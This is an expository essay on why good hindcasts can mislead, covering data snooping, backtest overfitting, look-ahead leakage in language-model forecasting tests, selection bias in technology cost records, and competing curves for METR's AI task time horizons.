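Stefan Nagel replied in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025) by working out what the fitted model does. When the coefficients greatly outnumber the months, the forecast is a weighted average of the 12 past returns, with the most weight on months when the 15 variables were most like today's. These variables change slowly, so those are usually the most recent months. Trading on the forecast therefore means betting that the market will keep moving as it has lately, a strategy called momentum, and making smaller bets when the variables are volatile.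 This strategy happened to do well historically.

Nagel then applied the method to artificial data in which returns tended to reverse. The method still produced the same momentum strategy, which performed poorly. Because the strategy was the same whether returns continued or reversed, this is strong evidence that the model had not learned a pattern from its twelve months of data. It does not refute the more general claim that a large model with heavy shrinkage can forecast better than a small one without it, which is consistent with the chemicals example. But twelve returns can determine at most twelve quantities, so the model had far less freedom to fit the data than its 12,000 parameters suggest. The dispute is also about forecasts one month ahead, where mistakes in a trend have little time to grow.

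### What the count of parameters leaves out

A parameter does less harm when more data bear on it. For a parabola fitted to *n* yearly points, the sum of squares that reveals the curvature is

*n*(*n*² − 1)(*n*² − 4)/180.

This gives 528 for ten points, as used earlier, and 17,556 for twenty. With deviations of 10%, doubling the record from ten points to twenty lowers the smallest curvature worth including by a factor of nearly six, from 0.0044 to about 0.0008. Pooling 40 ten-year records would lower it by a similar factor if all 40 technologies had the same curvature and independent deviations. The M5 entrants had up to 59 million daily sales figures for individual products and needed to forecast only 28 days.

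The other thing the count misses is how each parameter changes the forecast as the horizon grows.

| Extra parameter | Effect of a mistake in it on a long-range forecast |
|---|---|
| Curvature of a parabola | Grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the window |
| Yearly trend | Grows in proportion to the horizon |
| Yearly trend, once damped | Levels off |
| Effect of a weekday or holiday | Stays the same size each time the day comes round |
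| Farmer and Lafond's shared carry-over | Does not move the forecast, only the range around it |

A model of hourly electricity demand may need dozens of parameters for the hours, weekdays and seasons, and almost all of them are the harmless kind. Yearly technology costs have no seasons, and nearly everything a forecaster wants to know about them is in the trend. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* covered 25 studies of trend extrapolation for technologies and concluded that more evidence is needed to show whether hybrid machine-learning models beat traditional methods in this field. Someone with fifteen years of costs can still use damping, shrinkage and averaging, none of which needs a large model.

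## When a good hindcast does not mean a good forecast

Damping, shrinkage and averaging all have settings, and a hindcast is the obvious way to choose them. A forecaster who tries every combination of five damping values, four window lengths and three ways of averaging has tested 60 methods on the same past. Even if all 60 are equally good, one will score best by chance, and its score will overstate how well it forecasts. A hindcast can also make a law look better than it is in other ways, most of which leave signs that a reader can look for.

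### The best of many useless laws

Suppose a cost rises or falls each year purely by chance, so that any law has a 50% chance of getting the direction right. If a law makes ten forecasts, each one year ahead, the probability that it gets at least nine directions right is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%, so a score of nine looks like strong evidence that the law works. The table gives the chance that at least one of several such laws scores nine or ten, if their guesses are unrelated.

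| Useless laws tried | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one gets at least nine right | 1% | 10% | 66% | over 99.9% |

The law with the best hindcast should get about five of the next ten years right. In practice, most candidate laws are variations on one another, so a hundred of them amount to fewer than a hundred independent tries, but nobody knows how many fewer.

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, compares data snooping to a newsletter scam. The swindler tells half of a large mailing list that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then repeats this with only those who got the correct prediction. After several rounds, the remaining readers have seen only correct forecasts and may be willing to pay for the next one.

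White's remedy is to compare the best law tried with the best that luck would produce in a search of the same size:

1. For each law and each forecast, take the squared error of a simple benchmark minus the squared error of the law. Average these differences for each law and note the largest average.
2. Build an artificial test period by drawing blocks of consecutive dates at random from the real one. Use the same dates for every law, so that their errors stay as closely related as they really are.
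3. Average each law's differences over the artificial period and subtract its real average. This removes any true advantage and leaves only luck. Note the largest result.
4. Repeat this 500 times or more. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the largest lucky advantage exceeds the real one from step 1.

White tried this on daily returns of the S&P 500 share index. Choosing three predictors at a time from 29 common trading indicators gave 3,654 regressions. White scored each on 758 days from June 1991 to May 1994, against a benchmark that always forecast the average past return. The best regression had a p-value of 0.107 when tested as though it were the only one, which some researchers would call borderline. Allowing for the search raised the p-value to 0.367, so if no regression could beat the benchmark except by luck, the best of the 3,654 would still do this well more than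 a third of the time.

The check works only if the researcher includes every law tried. It also needs a long test period, because ten overlapping cost forecasts contain almost no separate blocks to draw from. If the database covers many technologies, redrawing whole technologies would make more sense than redrawing dates.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, measure how often the investment rule that did best in one half of the past ranks in the bottom half of the rules in the other. They divide the test period into 16 blocks and, for each of the 12,870 ways to choose eight, find the best rule on those eight blocks and its rank on the other eight. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of choices for which that rule ranks below the median on the other eight blocks.

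They generated 1,000 daily prices at random and searched for the best monthly trading rule. Each rule had four settings: the day to buy or sell, how long to hold, when to cut losses, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of the 8,800 combinations had a Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its volatility, of 1.27 a year. A standard test put the chance that the true ratio was below zero at less than 1%, yet the probability of overfitting was 55%. They then added a real pattern to new random prices by raising returns on the first five days of each month. The best rule's Sharpe ratio rose only to 1.54, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%.

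Bailey and colleagues point out that the probability will also be high if all the rules are about equally good. Moore's, Wright's and Goddard's laws forecast almost equally well in the 2013 contest, so the winner on half of the data might often rank low on the other half. The data then could not rank the laws, even if all of them forecast well. People can also abuse the measure by hiding failed trials or adding rules that were bound to fail, which makes the chosen rule look better.

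Readers can seldom apply either check themselves. In a companion article, *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, the same four researchers complain that analysts rarely report how many configurations they tried. One warning sign is a law with oddly specific settings, such as a 13-year window and a damping value of 0.87, and no report of how it performs with 12 years or 0.90. The 2013 contest does fairly well here, because Nagy and colleagues took all six laws from earlier literature and reported the one they dropped.

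### Choosing where the test starts

A researcher with a single law can still get many tries by moving the date at which the hindcast begins. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated how often this makes useless parameters appear to improve forecasts. They compared two nested laws, refitting both before each forecast to all the data available by then. If the researcher fixes the start date in advance, the test wrongly favours the larger law 5% of the time. If the researcher tries every start date between 10% and 90% of the way through the record and reports the one that most favours the larger law, the error rate rises to 15% for one useless parameter and nearly 22% for five.

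Most of the false wins come from late starts. Even a search limited to starts between 80% and 90% of the way through the record produces them more than 10% of the time. This is probably because moving the start from 80% to 90% removes half of the test years and is almost a new test, while moving it from 10% to 20% removes only a ninth of them and barely changes the result. A real advantage is easiest to detect with an early start, which leaves more years to test. A short test period at the end of a long record, chosen for no stated reason, is therefore a reason for suspicion.

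Hansen and Timmermann tested forecasts of monthly American share returns between 1926 and 2010. They added one predictor, the gap in yield between lower-rated and top-rated corporate bonds, to a forecast equal to the average past return. Depending on where the test started, the predictor either raised the total squared error by 6.8 times the variance of the errors or lowered it by 2.0 times that variance, so a paper reporting only one start could have shown either result.

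Someone who has searched over all the possible starts can correct for the search. With one extra parameter, the smallest p-value has to be below about 1.3% to count as significant at the 5% level. Plotting the result for every possible start is even simpler.

### Information from after the origin

Look-ahead leakage occurs when a hindcast uses information from after the forecast origin. The easiest kind to overlook comes from revised data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of Enron, an energy company that drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many databases no longer hold the original figures, so a trading rule tested on them could avoid Enron's shares in 2000 because of figures that nobody saw until 2002.

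Technology cost records can also leak later information into a hindcast. Researchers compile many of them years afterward, and statisticians revise the price indices used to remove inflation. In their 2017 comparison of Wright's and Moore's laws, Lafond and colleagues estimated production before each record began from the growth rate over the whole record, which a forecaster early in the record would not have known. The effect is probably small, since those hindcasts already used actual later production.

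A law's formula can itself reflect hindsight. The cost records for most chemicals in this database come from a book published in 1972, while the SKC law dates from 2000 and the Nordhaus law from 2009. Their inventors could have known roughly how chemical costs had behaved. This doesn't seem to have helped, as these two laws forecast worst at long horizons. But a law that does much better on data from before its publication than on data from after it has probably benefited from hindsight.

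The problem is much larger for language models. A researcher who wants to know how well a model predicts events can ask it about events that have already happened, but the model may have read about them in training. Paleka and colleagues describe three further ways for the answer to leak:

- The choice of questions can give the answer away. One set contained only questions that had resolved by January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Since a "no" could not be certain until 2036, the answer had to be "yes". At least 3.8% of the questions in that set had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of those in another set were trivial for a similar reason.
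- Search engines leak even when the researcher restricts them to old pages. Some pages carry the wrong date, and the engine ranks old pages using what people now find important. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became widely known only with the Covid pandemic.
- A model's stated training cutoff, the date at which its knowledge is supposed to end, is only approximate. When a system prompt told one version of GPT-4o that its cutoff was a month later than the official one, it described a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi from that month. It might have guessed the date, as people were already discussing a visit.

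Telling the model to ignore what it learned later does not solve the problem. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models cannot reliably date their own knowledge. The paper's method instead breaks the model's reasoning into separate claims and traces each to a date.

A little leakage goes a long way. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assume that leaked information pulls a forecast some fraction *w* of the way from the honest probability to the true outcome. The remaining error is 1 − *w* times the honest one. Its square is (1 − *w*)² times as large, so the leak removes a share

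1 − (1 − *w*)² = *w*(2 − *w*)

of the squared error. Suppose a model would honestly give a 40% chance to something that then happened, a squared error of 0.36. A leak that pulls it halfway to the truth raises the forecast to 70% and cuts the squared error to 0.09. Half of the leak gives three-quarters of the benefit.

The usual check compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff and treats a drop as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie showed that this check can flag a model that has no leakage. They scored five leading models only on questions resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so the models could not have seen the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions. Zhang and Stadie conclude that a model's knowledge becomes outdated, so it forecasts events soon after its cutoff better than later ones. They also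 prove that scores alone cannot separate this effect from leakage, however many questions the researcher asks.

Researchers can distinguish leakage from stale knowledge in two ways. Knowledge goes stale gradually but leakage stops at the cutoff, so a sudden drop in accuracy there points to leakage. Researchers can also compare the model with an older one that could not have seen any of the answers but goes stale in the same way. On leading models, these methods showed one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff, and no significant leakage in five models whose scores had dropped in the simple comparison.

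The safest test uses only events after the model's release, because the training data can't include them. The same applies to the pretrained forecasting models in the last section, whose developers could have trained on the share prices used to test them. But under this test, a ten-year forecast from a model released this year can't be scored for ten years.

### Which technologies got into the test

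Farmer and Lafond wanted to study technologies that were improving, so they dropped the 13 of their 66 whose average yearly fall in cost was not statistically significant at the 10% level. These included nuclear electricity, whose logarithmic cost had risen by 0.13 a year, as well as corn, crude oil and motor gasoline.

The filter used each full record, which a forecaster at an early origin would not have had. If a product's log cost falls by 0.10 a year for ten years and then rises by 0.10 a year for ten more, its average change is zero, so the filter removes it. Yet a ten-year forecast from the turning point would have been too low by a factor of 7.4, one of the worst misses in the database. A filter on the full record tends to remove the technologies whose progress stopped or reversed.

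Leaving out technologies merely because they were flat should not change how errors grow with the horizon, because the expected forecast error in the formula for the random walk with drift does not depend on the drift. The 13 excluded technologies would have added 1,717 forecasts to the 8,212 from the others, about a fifth more. Nearly half of these are for corn and refined cane sugar, and Farmer and Lafond's estimates suggest that shocks to those two costs reverse the following year. Errors for such products should grow more slowly than a random walk predicts, so including the 13 might have reduced the average error at long horizons.

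This selection effect matters more to someone with a new product whose cost has fallen for five years. The 53 technologies were selected because they got cheaper over their whole records, so they cannot be used to estimate how often an early decline does not last. In the unfiltered set, one technology in five had no reliable decline over its whole record. Farmer and Lafond found the same pattern after randomly removing half of the 53, but that test cannot reveal what the 13 excluded technologies would have added. A fairer filter would test for a decline at each forecast origin, using only the data up to that point.

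Farmer and Lafond also chose the 63% carry-over of yearly shocks to match the same errors it was supposed to explain, although estimates from the cost records were about 25%. They did so because the records were too short to estimate a separate value reliably for each technology.

Using one value for all the technologies protects against overfitting, but the match is then only weak evidence that the law is right. The chosen value is at least cautious. With a carry-over of 25%, the chance that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013 would have been about 3%, instead of the published 5%. Choosing the value on half of the technologies and checking it on the other half would have made the agreement more convincing.

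### A change that the record does not contain

None of these precautions protects against a future that differs from the past. White's check and the overfitting probability both rely on reshuffling the same history, and Bailey and colleagues warn that their method accounts for a break in the trend only if the break is in the data. The cost of building coal-fired power plants, for example, fell for decades and then began to rise around 1980. Hindcasts on data up to 1979 would not have revealed the coming rise.

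Farmer and Lafond answer that their records contain several clear breaks, and that the measured errors include the effects of those breaks. This is the best argument for pooling many technologies, because fifty records will include some breaks even if a single record has none. Pooling helps less when one break hits many products at once. Most of the 53 technologies are chemicals, and most of their records come from that 1972 book, so they stop just before the oil price rises of 1973 and 1974. The database therefore contains little evidence of how the costs of oil-based chemicals respond when oil becomes several times more expensive.

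It can also take a long time to notice that a trend has ended. Suppose the cost of solar modules, which had fallen by 0.10 a year in log terms with a volatility of 0.15, stopped falling. After *n* years the log cost would be 0.10*n* above the forecast. If shocks are independent, the typical error from shocks alone is 0.15√*n*, so the gap would take nine years to reach twice the typical error. With the 63% carry-over it would take about 17.

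A forecaster can look for earlier warnings in the errors. If the forecasts from the last several origins were all too high or all too low, the trend may have changed, although overlapping forecasts tend to have similar errors anyway. Another warning is a forecast that requires something absent from past records. In 2015, Farmer and Lafond noted that if solar energy kept growing at its past rate, it could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. They presented this as a simple extrapolation without error estimates.

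### Published forecasts and what happened

Three forecasts from these studies, including the solar extrapolation, can now be compared with what happened. The outcomes in the table are approximate and vary by country and type of panel.

| Forecast | Value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity from household solar panels in 2020, from data to 2009 | 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, range 3 to 12 | Roughly 13 to 20 cents in the United States, without subsidies |
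| Solar modules in 2020, from data to 2013 | $0.41 per watt, 95% range $0.13 to $1.30 | Roughly $0.20 to $0.40 |
| Solar share of world energy consumption in 2027 | 20% | About 7% of electricity in 2024, and a much smaller share of all energy |

The American outcome is two to three times as high as the first forecast, by Nagy and colleagues. It lies outside their range, but they say the range shows the expected error, not a confidence limit, so misses of this size should be fairly common. The second forecast comes from Farmer and Lafond's formula, which starts at $0.82 in 2013 and falls by 0.10 a year in log terms. The outcome was at or below this forecast and well inside its range. The third forecast was far too high.

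The first two probably differ because a household system includes much more than modules, and Farmer and Lafond note that the cost of the rest has not fallen as fast. They also report that installation cost about twice as much per watt in the United States as in Germany. As modules get cheaper, the other parts make up a growing share of the total cost. Suppose modules make up 80% of a cost and fall by 10% a year, while the rest falls by 3%. At first the total falls by 8.6% a year, but after twenty years it falls by only 6.3%, even though each part is still falling at the same rate. A law fitted to the total in the early years will therefore forecast costs that are too low.

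Cost forecasts for energy technologies more broadly have mostly been too high. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared forecasts made in various past years for six energy technologies with costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from expert surveys and others from Wright's or Moore's law. The laws' ranges contained the 2019 cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and the laws' middle forecasts were closer to it. But every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies.

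Only the forecasts from the laws could have gained from hindsight, because researchers made them after the 2019 costs were known, while the experts answered before. The gain was probably small, since the formulas are old and simple. The experts' ranges were a clearer weakness. For ten technologies in 2030, they were generally narrower than the ranges from the laws, although the experts' earlier ranges had missed more often.

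One reason for experts' caution may be social. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar had done that. It may help to ask them about the technology itself instead. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation needs customising, and researchers turn the ratings into a rate of cost decline. The resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100% for onshore wind and two kinds of solar power. This test was also a hindcast, because the researchers ran it in 2024 on technologies whose costs had already fallen.

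Meng and colleagues attribute the underestimates to structural change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. This is plausible, but the hindcasts on the larger database missed in the opposite direction, with actual costs slightly higher than forecast at long horizons. A correction learned from one group of technologies could therefore make forecasts for another group worse. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many energy projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries. But neither this bias nor the fall in prices is guaranteed to last. Solar prices rose in early 2021 when polysilicon, the main raw material of most panels, became much more expensive, and Gambhir warned that falling prices could reach a floor.

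In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way and colleagues (2022) use such forecasts of energy technology costs, with ranges of uncertainty, to estimate the cost of the whole energy system under three scenarios. They conclude that a rapid move to green energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with continuing to use fossil fuels, even without counting the damage from climate change.

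A good record in hindcasts supports the forecast that solar power and batteries will keep getting cheaper. But how much a fast transition would save also depends on whether production causes costs to fall, which the hindcasts of Moore's and Wright's laws could not settle. If costs fall with time alone, a fast transition would save money only by replacing fossil fuels earlier. It would also be the kind of change that is missing from the historical record.

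## A current case: which curve describes AI progress?

The best-known forecasting law for AI concerns the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Researchers have since argued over whether that exponential trend will continue, speed up or level off. The record is short, a few candidate laws fit it about equally well, and the forecasts that matter most are several years out.

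### What METR measures

METR estimates how long each task in its suite takes a skilled person, mostly by paying software engineers, machine learning researchers and security specialists to attempt it. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that curve crosses 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours.

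The dispute is about how the horizon *H* changes with a model's release date *t*. Four shapes have serious supporters:

- **Exponential.** The logarithm of *H* is a straight line, so *H* doubles at regular intervals. This is Moore's law with the sign reversed.
- **Faster than exponential.** The logarithm of *H* bends upward, and each doubling takes less time than the one before.
- **S-shaped.** *H* grows almost exponentially at first, passes an inflection point at half its ceiling, and then levels off.
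- **Broken line.** The logarithm of *H* follows one straight line up to some date, or for one kind of model, and a steeper one afterwards.

### The S-curve of February 2026

In the preprint *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (9 February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to the METR horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve has three parameters: the ceiling, the steepness and the date of the inflection point. Its average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, and its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, already in the past. METR had said that its own S-curve put the inflection point far in the future.

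Those errors are in squared minutes, which gives the latest models nearly all the weight. GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max one of 173 minutes. A curve that misses both by a factor of two has about a thousand times as much squared error on the second. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the horizons in minutes. They then scored both curves by squared error in minutes, which the S-curve had been fitted to minimise.

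They also fitted a more elaborate exponential law, which includes METR's as a special case. Its error was 2,875, more than eight times that of the simpler law, because they fitted it to different data, the models' successes and failures on individual tasks.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and in-sample. They say they wanted only to show that existing forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast. They prefer to explain AI capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for "reasoning", the training of models to work through a problem at length before answering. They prove that a product of several S-curves with staggered inflection points keeps growing fast until it passes the last inflection point. In their fit, the base model's curve reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the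 reasoning curve was due to reach its own in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless a new breakthrough starts another S-curve. That exception makes the explanation hard to refute, since any continued growth could be attributed to a new breakthrough.

### What METR measured next

The simple S-curve can be tested because it implies a ceiling, which is twice its value at the inflection point. METR's estimates for the models released closest to the inflection date were 94 minutes (o3, April 2025) and 109 minutes (Grok 4, July 2025), so the ceiling would be about 200 minutes.

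| Model | METR published | Tasks in suite | Horizon (hours) | 95% range (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 170 | 2.3 | 1.1–4.7 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 170 | 2.9 | 1.4–6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 170 | 4.8 | 1.8–20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, measured again | January 2026 | 228 | 5.3 | 2.8–12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 228 | about 12 | 5.3–66 |
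| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | new suite | about 40 | not known |

The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was above the ceiling before the preprint came out, though its range reached well below three hours. Eleven days after the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose whole range is above the ceiling.

The suite changed twice over this period. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and doubled the number that take people eight hours or more. The change raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, with a range of 107 to 161. By May 2026 the new suite was running out of hard tasks too, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

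The latest figures come from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, taken here as 40 hours, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Most human times in the newest suite are estimates, so the 40-hour figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than ten for the S-curve to fit.

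The exponential also did badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model when METR published its trend in March 2025, had a horizon of 56 minutes. Doubling that every 196 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2019, gives about nine hours by November 2026. Even forecasters who allowed for some acceleration were too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March, after the Opus 4.6 measurement, Cotra called these forecasts "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

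### A hindcast from November 2025

A small hindcast can test all four shapes in the same way. METR lists horizons on its original suite for eight of the 15 models that Ge and colleagues used. These are three versions of GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024 and five reasoning models from 2025. The table shows each shape fitted to those eight horizons. The origin is 19 November 2025, when the last of the eight models was released. The S-curve is fitted to the horizons in minutes, as in the preprint, and the other shapes to their logarithms. The faster-than-exponential curve is a parabola on the logarithmic scale, and the broken line is one straight line for the GPT-4 versions and another for the reasoning models.

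| Curve | Parameters | In-sample error (squared minutes) | In-sample log error | Forecast for February 2026 (hours) | Forecast for November 2026 (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | 136 | 0.32 | 4.0 | 12 |
| S-curve | 3 | **51** | 1.35 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Broken line | 4 | 85 | **0.10** | 4.2 | 13 |
| Parabola in logs | 3 | 644 | 0.24 | **6.6** | **60** |
| Measured | | | | about 12 | about 40 |

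The S-curve has the smallest error in minutes but the worst forecasts. Its inflection point again falls in June 2025. If the S-curve is fitted to the logarithms instead, the best ceiling is infinite, which turns the curve into the exponential. This happens because an S-curve can only bend downward on a logarithmic scale, and these eight points bend slightly upward.

The parabola has by far the largest error in minutes but the best forecasts, so an extra parameter helped here. The result is fragile, though. Without GPT-4o, one of the eight models, the parabola's forecast for November falls from 60 hours to 22. Its curvature is only about two standard errors from zero. The test also has just one origin and two outcomes, and METR measured those outcomes on different suites from the one used for the fit.

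The broken line fits the logarithms best but forecasts barely better than the exponential. The steeper line for reasoning models has a doubling time of 177 days, close to the 175 days for the single line through all eight.

Several analysts have preferred a broken line. The post *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January update, puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. Whether a penalty for parameters supports such a break depends on which penalty the analyst uses. On the eight models, the broken line scores better than the single line by 14 points on AIC, a wide margin, but worse by 10 points on AICc. An analyst using AICc on this record would also have rejected the parabola and chosen the exponential, which then forecast a third of the measured horizon.

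### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

The most thorough test so far is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared eight curves on four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score;
- the logarithm of the METR time horizon;
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks;
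- an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools.

The table lists the curves in Epoch AI's order, from slowest to fastest growth. Here *y* is the score and *t* is the time since the first observation. The METR score is the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line in *y* means the time horizon grows exponentially.

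| Curve | Form | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | 2 |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and other models | 4 |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two joined at a date chosen by the Bayesian criterion | 2 or 4 |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | 3 |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | 3 |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*p*</sup> | 4 |
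| Exponential | *a* + *b*e<sup>*ct*</sup> | 3 |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*<sub>0</sub> − *t*) | 3 |

The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at the date *t*<sub>0</sub>. Epoch AI constrained the last five curves so that they could not bend downward, and included no S-curve. The test therefore can't settle the argument with Ge and colleagues, though a slowdown might have shown up in the reasoning split or the piecewise line.

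Epoch AI used a training window that grew by one observation at a time. The first window ended in January 2024 for the METR horizon, June 2024 for ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI scored the forecasts on the next observation and on all observations within the next 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had chosen in advance to treat six months as the main forecast horizon. It also prepared each data set in four ways, including one that used only models that set a new record and one that filled in a value for every day so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress.

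Epoch AI tested how stable the rankings were by dropping one observation at a time, or one block containing a tenth of the days, and ranking the curves again. It counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials among the best performers. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test. It can show whether the ranking depends on one model, but not whether the whole period was unusual.

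The reasoning split forecast best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several faster-than-linear curves also did well on each of the three, so Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, the single line forecast best. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent training has not focused on such constrained tasks, but adds that the test had little power to detect a break, since there was only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

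The three wins are not independent evidence, because the measures cover mostly the same models and all lean towards programming and mathematics. In those fields computers can check answers, so developers can train models by reinforcement learning. If reasoning models brought a one-off improvement on that kind of task, all three measures would show it.

### How much the reasoning split owes to hindsight

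OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model in the METR data, in September 2024. At the first METR forecast origin, in January 2024, a forecaster had no reason to fit a separate line for reasoning models because they did not exist yet. In its account, Epoch AI does not explain how the split curve was used to make forecasts before there were enough reasoning models to fit a second line.

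Forecasters could have separated reasoning models from others from late 2024, when OpenAI presented o1 as a new kind of model. But they could also have split the record in many other ways, such as by model size, company or tool use. Epoch AI chose the reasoning split in 2026, when it was clear that reasoning models had mattered. It notes that the label covers several changes made within a few months of each other, including more computing power spent on each answer and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

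The split also has an advantage like the one Wright's law had in the cost hindcasts, because its test forecasts use information about which future models will be reasoning models. This advantage matters less for forecasts made today, because nearly all leading models now reason.

The piecewise line is a useful control because its break was estimated from the data in each training window. It did not come first on any measure. Some of the gap between it and the split probably arises because the split was given the location of the break in advance. The split also has the advantage of allowing a sudden jump in level, while the piecewise line can only change slope.

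The split may still describe the past accurately, but its forecasting record is weak evidence of how it will perform at the next change of regime. A forecaster can draw the new line only after several models of the new kind have appeared.

### What a six-month test says about five years

Six months ahead, the candidate curves' forecasts differ by little more than the measurement error. In the hindcast on eight models, the parabola's forecast for May 2026 is 2.3 times the exponential's, and METR's error ranges have usually extended about a factor of two in either direction. Five years ahead, the exponential gives a horizon of about 4,000 hours, or two working years. The parabola gives an implausible three billion hours, and the S-curve still gives 3.5 hours.

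A six-month test mostly measures whether a curve has the right level and current slope. A five-year forecast depends on how the slope will change, which a six-month test hardly measures. Testing up to 12 months, as Epoch AI also did, helps only a little.

There are also few separate tests. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the METR measure has room for four non-overlapping six-month periods, and WeirdML has room for only two. Any five-year forecast scored on this record would have to be fitted to only a handful of models, because METR has measured just three leading models from before 2023.

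Many comparable series, such as the cost records that exist for dozens of technologies, would provide better evidence for long forecasts. AI has no such set because the available benchmarks mostly track the same models over the same three years.

### Whether the data can tell the curves apart

In a February 2026 post, the statistician Jonas Moss argued, according to its title, that METR's data cannot distinguish between trajectories. Ge and colleagues agree that the data alone cannot rule out either the exponential or the plateau, which was a fair judgement when they wrote it. Later measurements have ruled out their simple S-curve, which had a ceiling of about three hours, but not S-curves in general. An S-curve with a ceiling of 10,000 hours would still look like an exponential today. METR explains that it doesn't fit an S-curve because, with only the left side of the curve to go on, small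 changes in the data produce very different ceilings.

The horizons themselves are also uncertain, which makes the problem worse. In a January 2026 METR note, Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, wrote that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Two months later METR (2026) reported that results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as its suite ran out of hard tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less.

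The growth rate is much more robust than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in late November, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3.

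An error that affects all tasks equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error that mainly affects long tasks bends the line, which could look like acceleration or hide it. METR's January suite had 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them, relying on estimates for the rest. If those estimates are twice as long as they should be, the latest models' measured progress includes one doubling that never happened, which is almost a third of a year's growth at the recent pace. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with this concern about the acceleration seen in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the related concern that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which can't be tested with the public data.

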